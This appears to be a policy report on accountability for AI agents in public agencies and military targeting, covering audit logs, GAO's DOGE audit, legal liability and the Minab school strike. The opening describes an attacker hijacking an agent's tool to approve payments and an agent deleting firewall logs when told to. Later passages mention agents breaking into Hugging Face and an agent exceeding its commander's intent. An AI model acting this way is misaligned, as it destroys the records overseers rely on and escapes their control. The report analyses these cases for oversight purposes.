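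An identity shows which agent acted, but not always who caused it to act. In one of the allied agencies' scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a procurement agent uses and then approves payments through the agent. The log shows a trusted agent doing its usual work. To find the attacker, an investigator would also need a record of what the tool sent to the agent.

In another scenario, a malicious employee asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. The allied agencies therefore recommend that agents have no write access to logs, and that a person review any request to delete them. These measures protect logs from the agent and from a junior employee, but not from an agency's own leaders, who can order an administrator to delete them.

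### What is required, and what is only advice?

The allied document is entirely advisory. Its detailed measures appear under the heading "recommended best practices", and it sets no penalty for ignoring them. The agencies wrote it to keep systems secure, so it gives the public no right to an explanation. Its boldest recommendation is using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Suspending benefits or preparing strike options for a commander would not qualify, even though the US National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, helped to write the document.

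Canada's guide is also mostly advice, but it refers departments to binding rules in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Under the directive, a department must assess a system's impact before putting it into service, publish the results, review them when the system's functions or scope change, and tell people in advance that it will automate decisions about them. The directive applies to systems that make or support administrative decisions, meaning those that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

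The benefits agent would therefore have to meet the directive's requirements. An agent that only schedules meetings would not, and its department would have just the guide's advice on identities and logs, and general duties such as record-keeping and privacy. The directive might not cover a coding agent, even one that wrote software that later helped to decide claims, but it would cover the finished software.

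Advice can still influence how a court or an auditor judges an agency. An agency that shared one login among 20 agents after five governments had warned against it would have trouble arguing that it took reasonable care. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) tells clients to prepare for stricter compliance expectations and to build "defensible records" of how they reduced the risks.

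Many agencies may not be organised to follow such advice. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six officials from six German federal, state and municipal agencies. The officials described well-established oversight only where the law required it, as with data protection. Few of their organisations had rules specifically for AI, such as logging requirements, and only one official knew of a body in their organisation with formal authority to oversee AI.

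Compliance units in these agencies could veto a project, but project teams consulted them only at certain points, such as when a project started or began using new data. Oversight generally stopped after a system was approved. This approach suits a program that changes twice a year much better than an agent that devises a new method overnight. Relations between compliance staff and project teams were often adversarial, and some officials said they scaled projects back before compliance staff saw them. Projects went better when compliance experts sat on the team that ran them.

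Schmitz and colleagues conclude that the departments using agents should take on more of the daily oversight, with some central coordination. They want separate monitoring tools for technical staff and for caseworkers, who need an agent's actions described in terms of their own work. But they also found in their interviews that staff outside digital units had heavy workloads and few digital skills, so the proposal would need money for training and staff time. Six interviews in one country can't show how common these problems are. The officials interviewed had all taken a course on AI in the public sector, so they may come from better-prepared agencies than most.

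### Who may read the log?

Neither the Canadian guide nor the allied document gives an outsider the right to see a log. In the United States that right comes from other laws, which Congress wrote long before AI agents existed. The Federal Records Act forbids agencies to destroy records without authorisation from the National Archives. But the archives' general rules let agencies delete many working files once they no longer need them, and an agency might put the agent's matching script in that category. It could then lawfully delete the script that explains the 4,000 altered entries while keeping the entries themselves.

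The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request a federal agency's records, with exceptions for classified material, trade secrets and some internal deliberations. An agent log could contain all three. Part of the record may also be on a vendor's servers. The act covers records that a contractor manages on an agency's behalf, but a vendor may argue that its model's built-in instructions belong to it. An agency can avoid much of this argument by specifying in the contract what the vendor must keep, for how long and who may inspect it. Outsiders who get detailed records can learn a lot from them, as METR did when it reconstructed how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

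Military logs will often be classified. An auditor with a security clearance may be able to read them but not publish their contents, so the public may learn little, as with the still unpublished inquiry into the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. AI may soon help decide what is classified. A memo that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg issued on 5 October gives the department six months to begin a small trial of the Automated Classification Management Environment, a set of AI tools that the Air Force developed (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*).

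If the trial succeeds, the system will become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions, the initial decisions about what information to make secret. Until now, specially designated officials have made those decisions. It is unclear from the memo whether the AI would make them itself or store and apply the officials' decisions.

The Pentagon has good reason to try alternatives to its present classification system. Hundreds of officials can classify information, and many of them use outdated software. In a notice, the Air Force acknowledged high error rates, frequent over-classification and a paper backlog of about 140 million pages. Josh Wallin, of the Center for a New American Security, told Lawrence that automation could reduce such mistakes but could also produce them faster. Adversaries might also piece together a secret from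 several documents that were each harmless alone.

The pilot could release old records to auditors and legislators sooner, but it could also apply one overcautious rule to every agent log in the department. An official who wrongly marks a document secret can be asked why. The classification system will need its own log to allow similar scrutiny, and someone outside the Pentagon will need permission to read it.

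### What happened when Congress's auditors asked about DOGE?

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress and has a legal right to see their records. From March 2025 to September 2026, it examined what DOGE, the cost-cutting office, could do in the computer systems of six agencies. It requested ordinary documents, such as lists of permissions and training records. The audit concerned people, not AI agents, but GAO would rely on the same legal right to obtain an agent's log.

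GAO's *Congress and the Public Lack Assurance That Systems and Data Were Protected* (2026) reports that DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems at four of the agencies, including systems with sensitive personal information. GAO could not determine whether team members could view or change that information. The table combines GAO's findings with details from Bracken's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (2026).

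| Agency | What it gave GAO | What it did not give GAO |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Access levels for eight systems; proof that six team members had a privacy briefing and four finished security training | Proof that the rest of the team finished the training |
| Department of Education | Confirmation that two of six team members had access; signed IT rules from five | The level of access; the sixth signed form |
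| Securities and Exchange Commission | Proof that one background check was under way and that another took place in 2017 | Confirmation that the 2017 check had a favourable result; whether access to a contracts system required more training |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | Partial information about which systems the team could use | Any answer about security controls |
| Small Business Administration | No answer about systems or controls | All the information GAO requested on both |
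| Department of Veterans Affairs | No answer about systems or controls | All the information GAO requested on both |

The first three agencies cited lawsuits or the nature of the information. The consumer bureau also complained of an "undue burden". The oceanic agency's general counsel argued that GAO had no authority to audit at the request of a committee's ranking member, its most senior member from the minority party. GAO replied that it had ample authority and routinely obtained this kind of information in other cybersecurity audits, and that it must keep the information as confidential as the agency head would.

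When an agency doesn't answer, an auditor can't tell whether it is hiding a record or never kept one. That uncertainty matters most at the Department of Veterans Affairs, where officials cancelled contracts that an AI script had labelled "munchable". In a separate review, GAO identified 206 DOGE personnel at the Executive Office of the President, which did not respond to requests for their training records and financial disclosures.

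An employee of the National Labor Relations Board alleged that DOGE staff unlawfully accessed its case files in March 2025. GAO's *National Labor Relations Board Detailees Did Not Access IT Systems* (2026) covers a later period, 16 April to 25 July 2025. GAO checked the sign-in logs for two DOGE staff members' accounts and found that neither had ever logged in. But the board had deleted their accounts on individual systems before GAO asked to see them, so GAO could not verify what the two would have been able to do. GAO left the March allegations to the board's inspector general, who was already investigating.

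GAO found that DOGE staff had broad access to three Treasury payment systems and that, because of weak controls, one team member had failed to secure information properly. GAO made six recommendations, but five months later, by its account, the responsible Treasury bureau had implemented none of them. Even when auditors can get the records and identify a fault, the agency may not fix it.

GAO's legal right to agency records is hard to enforce. The head of GAO can sue an agency for them, but in 2002 a federal judge dismissed such a suit over Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, ruling that the GAO head lacked standing. A congressional committee can subpoena records, but the minority party usually can't do so alone, and Democrats were in the minority when they requested the DOGE audit. Even if an agency keeps good logs, whether Congress sees them may depend on which party controls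 the committee.

Inspectors general could fill part of this gap. They work inside agencies, have a legal right to agency records and report to Congress as well as to the agency head. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. That September, a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate those who had sued, reasoning that the president could give notice and dismiss them again. The agencies that lost their inspectors general included Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration, the two that gave GAO no answers.

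The offices kept working after the dismissals, so internal audits continued. But an inspector general who expects to be fired for an unwelcome report has a reason to write a milder one. Neither the dismissals nor this pressure depends on AI, and a perfect log of an agent's actions would not have prevented either.

### Could AI do the auditing?

Auditors also have far more to read than they have time for, a problem AI could solve. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) argues that American government has faced the same dilemma since Congress created its first modern regulatory agency in 1887. Agencies need expertise to deal with complex technology, but that expertise makes their decisions hard for courts and Congress to understand. The usual response has been to demand more records and reasons, which have accumulated to the point that changing one number in an air-quality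 standard took three years and a 200-page explanation.

Earlier technology produced more records for scarce experts to read. AI can read the records itself, and Caputo expects it to let courts, Congress and the public question large files much more cheaply. Under Caputo's proposal, agencies would have to keep a "Model and System Dossier" on each AI system's purpose, versions, evaluation and monitoring. If a model update in effect changed the rule the model applied, the agency would have to go through a new legal process. Courts would give weight to an agency's decision if the agency had audited its AI against set standards, rather than because they trusted the agency's expertise.

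If reading a file costs almost nothing, an auditor need not rely on samples. The agency in the earlier example makes 50,000 decisions a day and has 40 reviewers and a fault that affects 50 cases. A 2% sample contains one faulty case on average. If an AI auditor read all 50,000, recognised 90% of faulty cases and wrongly flagged 1% of sound ones, it would flag 45 faulty cases and about 500 sound ones. At 17 minutes each, 22 reviewers could check all 545 flagged cases in a day and find 45 errors, compared with an average of one from the sample.

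That result depends on the AI auditor making different mistakes from the agent. If both run on the same model, or learned from similar data, the auditor may also accept a surname and date of birth as proof of identity. It would then miss all 50 cases, even though it reads every file. The remaining 18 reviewers could protect against this by checking about 440 randomly chosen cases a day, which would give them a 36% chance of including at least one faulty case on any day and about an 89% chance over five days. Using a different company's model as the auditor would also help, though two companies' models can still share a weakness.

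An AI auditor can also read only what the agency recorded. If the log omits the agent's temporary scripts, the auditor may judge every logged step proper and miss what the scripts did. It can find some gaps by comparing the log with records the agent doesn't control. If the payments database shows 4,000 suspensions and the log contains 3,000, the log is incomplete. This comparison won't reveal an instruction that a manager gave by phone. It is also impossible if the agency withholds either record, so an AI auditor would not have helped GAO with the agencies that sent it nothing.

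The agency might also control the auditor. Caputo's proposal rewards agencies for auditing their AI, so an agency would have a reason to pick a lenient auditor, or to ask it only whether the agent followed instructions, not whether the instructions were lawful. Fixed auditing standards would limit this, provided the agency doesn't write them. Independent watchdogs have begun using AI themselves. *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* (Graham, 2026) reports that the Veterans Affairs inspector general's office uses Copilot Chat, a Microsoft chatbot, to review interview transcripts and other inspection data. The office's staff can choose their own questions, but they still need the department's records.

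A legislature could reduce that dependence by requiring agencies to send a copy of each agent log to an outside auditor as the agent works. The auditor would then have the record before anyone knew whether it was embarrassing. A central store of these logs would be an attractive target for hackers, and classified logs would need a separate store. An agency that ignores GAO's letters might also stop sending logs, but the auditor would know the same day that they had stopped.

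## Who can be punished when a machine helps choose a target?

If an AI agent recommends a target and the strike kills civilians by mistake, a court can punish the people who planned, approved or supervised the strike, but only if they were at fault. War-crimes charges usually require more than carelessness, so a careless American officer would more likely be charged with neglecting a duty. Some philosophers argue that learning machines can kill people without anyone deserving blame.

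### The responsibility-gap argument

Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004), an article about machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). Combined, their arguments run roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to blame people for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
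2. A learning machine acts in ways that its makers and users cannot fully control or foresee.
3. When such a machine does wrong, it may therefore be unfair to blame any of them.
4. Nobody can punish the machine, because it cannot suffer.
5. For some harms, then, nobody can fairly take the blame.

Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. A human pilot who did this would be a war criminal. But the programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose wrong targets, and the commander never ordered this attack. Sparrow argues that nobody can fight a war justly unless someone is responsible for the deaths in it, so armies should not use such weapons.

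Everyone in Sparrow's case may have behaved well, whereas in the problem of many hands investigators struggle to divide the blame among people who each did something wrong.

One reply is that the commander can be blamed for knowingly using an unpredictable machine. We also blame someone who fires a gun into a crowd, even though they can't foresee whom the bullet will hit. Peter Königs argues in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022) that people who believe in responsibility gaps have not made clear when one would arise, and he doubts that gaps would do as much harm as they fear.

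This reply is weaker if the commander took a reasonable risk. Suppose the machine made fewer mistakes than human analysts in realistic tests, and the army kept checking it. In *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp accept that there may be nobody to blame for a harm in such a case, but they deny that anybody should be, since accidents are often blameless. If the machine was too dangerous to use, they think it fair to blame the designers, manufacturers or regulators who let that happen. They worry instead about a "control gap", in which a machine's control over its actions falls short of what morality requires.

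The disagreement depends largely on whether a machine's wrongful attack is more like a crime or a brake failure. Sparrow's aircraft has reasons of its own, so the comparison with brakes seems wrong. It is much less clear that today's agents have reasons in that sense, and their mistakes are so well known that no commander could plausibly claim to be surprised by one. When an agent only recommends targets, a person still approves them. For these agents, the replies to Sparrow are more convincing than his argument.

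Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, suggest that whoever sets an agent to work must answer for what it does, even if they were not at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions. A minister answers for an unknown official's mistake in much the same way. On this view, someone can be held accountable for a killing that was nobody's fault, although criminal courts generally punish only people who were at fault.

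### What would a prosecutor have to prove?

Suppose an officer asks an agent to find enemy ammunition depots. The agent detects lorries visiting a warehouse at night and lists it as a depot. The officer approves a strike that kills 30 workers, and the warehouse turns out to have held only grain.

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires those who "plan or decide upon" an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. An officer considering a strike on a warehouse can probably wait for a drone to take a closer look, because the warehouse doesn't move, but she might have only seconds to judge a rocket launcher that is about to fire. An AI agent can make this duty more demanding. If the agent could have searched a month of images in a minute, the officer will find it harder to argue that the search wasn't feasible. The United States has not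 joined the protocol, but the Pentagon's law-of-war manual also requires feasible precautions.

Failing to verify a target is not automatically a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, covers attacks "intentionally" directed against civilians, but this officer thought she was attacking a depot. The court's judges have generally read its rules on intent to exclude recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Additional Protocol I instead uses "wilfully". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its commentary on the protocol, and the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia both take this to include recklessness but not ordinary carelessness.

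The United States has not joined the Rome Statute either, so an American officer would normally face a court-martial. Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice makes dereliction of duty an offence, even through simple neglect. If the neglect causes a death, the Manual for Courts-Martial allows up to 18 months' confinement and a bad-conduct discharge. The likely charges depend on what the officer knew and did.

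| The officer's conduct | Rome Statute | Additional Protocol I | US military law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the warehouse was civilian | War crime | War crime | Murder |
| Knew of a serious risk that it was civilian and attacked without checking | Probably no crime | War crime | Dereliction of duty, possibly involuntary manslaughter |
| Missed a risk that a careful officer would have checked | No crime | No crime | Dereliction of duty |
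| Checked as carefully as the situation allowed | No crime | No crime | No crime |

An officer affected by automation bias may never notice the risk, which would make her careless rather than reckless. Neglect also requires a standard of care, and armies have barely begun to set one for AI. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, published Australian doctrine does not specify what standard applies to a commander who has under 90 seconds to act on an AI's recommendation.

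Recklessness is harder to judge when an agent supplies targets in bulk. Suppose it is right about 95% of them, and the officer approves 100 without checking. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one target is wrong is

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.994

or more than 99%. She is almost certain to hit a civilian site, yet each target taken separately is probably a depot. Trials usually concern particular attacks, and for the warehouse the risk was one in twenty. The case for recklessness may be stronger against whoever decided that officers could approve 100 targets unchecked, because that decision created the whole risk.

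Mistaken strikes rarely led to prosecution before AI agents existed. In October 2015, a US gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for a nearby building. The US military disciplined 16 people with measures such as reprimands and suspension, but charged nobody with a crime. General Joseph Votel, who announced the findings in April 2016, said the term "war crimes" is typically reserved for intentional acts. An officer who relied on an AI agent could therefore escape prosecution after a mistaken strike for reasons unrelated to the agent.

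### Why command responsibility fits a machine badly

Command responsibility lets a court convict commanders for crimes they did not order. Under the Rome Statute, the court must find that the commander had effective control over the forces that committed the crime, knew or should have known about it, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it or have the offenders punished.

Command responsibility applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. An AI agent cannot commit one, because the law requires a guilty state of mind and applies only to people. An officer who approved a strike on a warehouse may not have committed a war crime either, if she made an honest mistake. Her commander would then have no crime to prevent or punish, even if he knew that the agent often mistook warehouses for depots.

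Part of the doctrine could be adapted. A commander can prevent further mistakes by withdrawing an agent that has made several, much as he might remove an unreliable soldier. But he can't discipline the agent or hand it over for trial. Extending the doctrine to machines would mean convicting a commander of failing to stop a crime that nobody committed. A legislature could more simply create a separate offence of recklessly deploying or failing to withdraw a dangerous system.

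Command responsibility still applies when the human subordinates are at fault. If officers knowingly approve doubtful targets without looking at them, their recklessness may amount to a war crime under Additional Protocol I. A commander who sees this and does nothing could then be liable. Under US law, he could also be guilty of dereliction of his own duty, even if no one else committed a crime.

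A Defense Department official told NOTUS that responsibility for using AI lawfully rests with "the human operator and the chain of command" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). That identifies whose conduct a court should examine, but prosecutors must still prove that a particular person was at fault.

### Checks before anyone uses a weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States reviews its weapons under its own rules. These reviews matter for punishment because they record what officials knew about a weapon's faults before anyone used it.

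The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* adds a second check by requiring senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. This rule would cover a drone whose makers retrained it to recognise a new class of vehicle, but it is less clear whether it would cover an agent that invents a new method during a mission.

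Some autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, as the U.S. Department of Defense noted when it announced the directive's 2023 edition. The department has said little about how it applies the directive or which weapons it has reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

President Trump ordered an update to the directive in June 2026. It was due by early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the danger of a rapid update, asking how the department would manage the risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 edition as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS he was less worried, because he trusts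 the military to want reliable weapons. But he thought it would be useful for Congress to write the central role of human judgment into law.

The official who spoke to NOTUS also said that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not have to mean a human in the loop. Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told The Washington Times (2024) that he no longer thought it possible to keep a human in the loop for every autonomous decision, but that someone would always be accountable. If an officer were tried, it would matter which of these accounts described her duty.

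### Agents that recommend but do not fire

Rules for autonomous weapons generally apply to systems that select and engage targets without further human intervention. The agent that listed the warehouse did not engage anything, and an officer approved the strike. The agent could therefore be exempt from the senior review for autonomous weapons, even though its mistake led to the deaths.

In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) argues that such agents can make human judgment ineffective even if they never fire a weapon. Armies want them for "data fusion", which means combining reports from many sensors and informants into one picture. In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander says there may be a hostage in one of several trucks and asks an agent to find out which. The agent interprets the request, decides which cameras to trust, can send a drone for another look,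 and decides when it has enough evidence to stop.

In the warehouse example, the agent would have made all these choices before the words "ammunition depot" appeared on the officer's screen. She could refuse the strike, but she would have to judge it from information the agent had assembled. Davidovic concludes that armies cannot justifiably use some of these agents in lethal operations, but that a ban is unrealistic.

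Commanders have always relied on other people's interpretations, but one difference with an agent is who does the interpreting. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, that conventional planning brings together many people with different expertise, who check one another. A court can also question or punish an analyst who ignored evidence of grain. If an agent replaces six analysts, the court loses six potential witnesses and defendants, although the agent's log might preserve more than the analysts would have remembered. It is unclear how far armies have replaced analysts with agents. The main example in Davidovic's paper is Lattice, a battle-management system made by Anduril, and Davidovic found no public evidence that it has a language-model agent at its core.

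The law of war still applies when an agent recommends targets. The duty to verify targets applies to people who plan an attack and to those who decide on it, so an officer who hands the planning to an agent keeps the duty. The Pentagon also has standards for developing targets. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes a 230-page manual on identifying and approving targets, which warns that a lack of due diligence can have serious strategic consequences. A prosecutor could use such standards to show that an officer neglected her duty. The standards don't require anyone to test an agent before it starts recommending targets.

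The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would close some of this gap. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it would require the Pentagon to set guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about using force, including software for planning operations and developing targets. The Senate's version, as NOTUS describes it, would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but does not define what that means. Unless the Pentagon defined the phrase more strictly, a commander could comply with a quick approval.

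The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, its general guidance on choosing and attacking targets, may be changing in the other direction. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, relays a Bloomberg report that in April 2026 the department approved a new version that gives AI a larger role in designating targets. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a blog post by the software company SoftwareSeni, interprets the change as moving commanders from starting strikes to monitoring strikes that AI starts. That would put them on the loop, contrary to the department's public assurances. But the Pentagon has not released the text, and a second-hand interpretation is weak evidence of what the doctrine requires.

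An officer accused of neglect could defend herself by showing that she followed the doctrine. If the doctrine told her to let strikes proceed unless she saw a problem, the people who wrote it would have more to explain than she would. Congress and the public can't question them about particular passages while the text remains secret.

### No treaty before 2028

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by an expert group called the GGE on LAWS, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. An agent that only recommends targets would fall outside this description. One that also sends armed drones to attack them might fall within it, because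 the draft covers the combined system.

The experts adopted their final report in September 2026, but in November the member states did not agree to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 98 states supported or were open to negotiating binding rules. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. The convention works by consensus, so either country could block a decision.

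*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the majority gave way during the last night of the conference. A proposed "protocol" became an "instrument" that might or might not be binding. Russia still objected to the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 on Saturday morning, the delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and dropped the other phrase.

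The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to draft the instrument, and states will decide its legal form only afterwards. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the convention, as states did to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia have joined neither of those treaties. For the next few years, courts will therefore have to judge the use of AI in targeting mainly under laws written for human decisions.

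### Control or command?

Many supporters of new rules want them to guarantee "meaningful human control" over the use of force, and DiNapoli urges the Pentagon to adopt this standard in place of the "human in the loop". Baum and colleagues explain that philosophers have set two conditions for such control. The first, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons, so the agent would not have listed the warehouse if it had held grain. The second, *tracing*, requires that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands its abilities and is in a suitable position to take moral responsibility for it. Neither condition requires a person to approve every action.

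A system can respond to immediate reasons while ignoring broader ones. Baum and colleagues cite a self-driving car that brakes and merges perfectly but hurries when its passenger wants above all to arrive safely. Similarly, an agent might identify every depot correctly but recommend striking one beside a bridge that the commander needs intact.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) object in *Meaningful Human Command* that meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They would replace it with meaningful human command. In the Australian doctrine they draw on, command includes responsibility, authority and accountability, whereas control is a narrower authority over how others carry out part of the work. Their model is mission command, which NATO has adopted. Under it, a commander sets the aim, acceptable risk and desired outcome, and trusts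 subordinates to decide how to achieve it.

The Pentagon wants people to direct machines in much this way. According to Davidovic, its Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize in January 2026 for software that can direct autonomous vehicles based on plain-language orders about effects, limits, timing and priorities.

But mission command depends on trust and shared understanding. A commander can ask a lieutenant to explain the plan back to her, and she knows they have had similar training. Baum and colleagues point out that an agent has no such professional upbringing, and that talking to it may not correct its tendencies. *The Agentic Database and Military Command* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) uses the phrase "insubordination by algorithm" for an AI system that exceeds its commander's intent. A lieutenant who did that could face a court-martial alongside the commander who failed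 to stop him. If an agent did it, the commander may be the only person who can be held accountable.

Meaningful human command would therefore have to ask more of commanders than mission command does now. Baum and colleagues propose that people write down the rules, limits and values an agent must follow, and the conditions in which it must stop and ask, then revise them after seeing what the agent does. In the warehouse example, the commander could have forbidden the agent to identify a depot from lorry traffic alone, and the log would show whether it obeyed. Annett and Giordano warn that tracing a recommendation to its data does not explain why an attack was morally justified, so the commander would still have to justify the attack herself. A court-martial could compare her written limits with those a careful commander would have set, and check whether she tightened them after the agent's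 earlier mistakes.

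## What did the Minab school strike show about accountability?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Maven, an AI system, had helped the US military choose that day's targets. Within two weeks, military investigators had traced the mistake to target data that was years out of date. According to later reports, staff had also relied too heavily on Maven. The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry in late November, a delay that AI does not explain, and there is no public sign that it has disciplined anyone.

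### How a school stayed on the target list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school occupied a building that once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence separating the building from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. Nearby watchtowers disappeared, and the site gained three public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. But the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps the US military develop targets, still labelled the building a military target when it passed its data to Central Command, the headquarters running the war. Officers there used the data to set the coordinates for the strike.

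An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine's office complained that the department kept revalidating the school as a military target.

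The military's images of the site were reportedly seven years old, but their age only partly explains why the school wasn't recognised. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, describes a commercial satellite image from 2018 that already showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Someone who looked carefully at the military's images, which would date from about 2019, could probably have recognised a school.

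It is unclear whose job it was to correct the entry. The Washington Post reported that each target has an agency responsible for keeping its information current (*Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A person familiar with the process thought that for this building it was either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff. Whichever was responsible may never have received the analyst's note.

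Commanders may have known that their information was old. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* recounts CNN's finding that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings appeared in the Pentagon's platform for developing targets.

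If these sources are right, the commanders' conduct looks closer to recklessness than carelessness. But the sources are anonymous, and their published accounts don't establish whether any commander saw a warning about this particular building.

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence reports so that officers can plan strikes in a single program. As the military planned the campaign, Maven suggested targets, ranked them by importance and supplied their coordinates, according to the Washington Post. It also used Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarise documents. The published accounts describe Maven as a decision-support system, because people still had to approve each target.

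It isn't known whether Maven proposed the school. The United States had spent decades drawing up target lists for a war with Iran, and a former senior defence official told the Washington Post that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on one.

Legal advisers normally review a proposed target, and a three-star commander usually approves it. The Pentagon has not said who approved the target in Minab. Commanders can also ask for "target vetting", a check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this check on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command asked for it.

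### The strike and its victims

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning, and staff at the school phoned parents to ask them to collect their children. The provincial governor said the missiles struck at around 10:45. One father told the Washington Post that he arrived at about 11:20 and was waiting at the front door when the first explosion threw him backwards. His two sons, aged seven and eight, died inside.

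Amnesty International (2026) found that the attackers had struck the school individually, along with 12 other structures in the neighbouring compound, so the missiles had not gone astray. Bloomberg reported that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds, though the father heard three or four explosions. Just Security notes that the United States is the only country known to use Tomahawks in this war.

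Counts of the dead vary. The most careful is by Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties. Airwars identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total between 157 and 168, according to *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Iran had published no full list of names, and families feared punishment for speaking to foreign media.

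Other sources give these figures:

- Iranian officials told reporters in March that at least 175 people had died, most of them children.
- National Public Radio, in Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), gave at least 165 civilians.
- Iranian state media reported 168 dead, according to the Associated Press. CNN attributes to them a higher figure of 168 children and 14 adults, which may mistake the total for the number of children.
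- The women's rights group Femena, introducing a report by Mohammadi (2026), *The Children of Minab*, gives 168 dead, including 110 students.
- O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives 156 dead, including 120 children.

### How much was AI to blame?

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they thought was a common human mistake in wartime. They were describing preliminary findings less than two weeks after the strike, when investigators did not yet know why nobody had double-checked the data.

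Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, took the same side a week later. Former military officials told Albergotti that the compound would have been a "deliberate target", which planners choose in advance from intelligence and satellite images. AI mostly helps the military find unknown or moving targets, so it had little to do with how a fixed building got onto the list. This is a good argument about the origin of the wrong label, but it rests largely on the military's normal way of choosing targets, which it may not have followed in the rush before this war.

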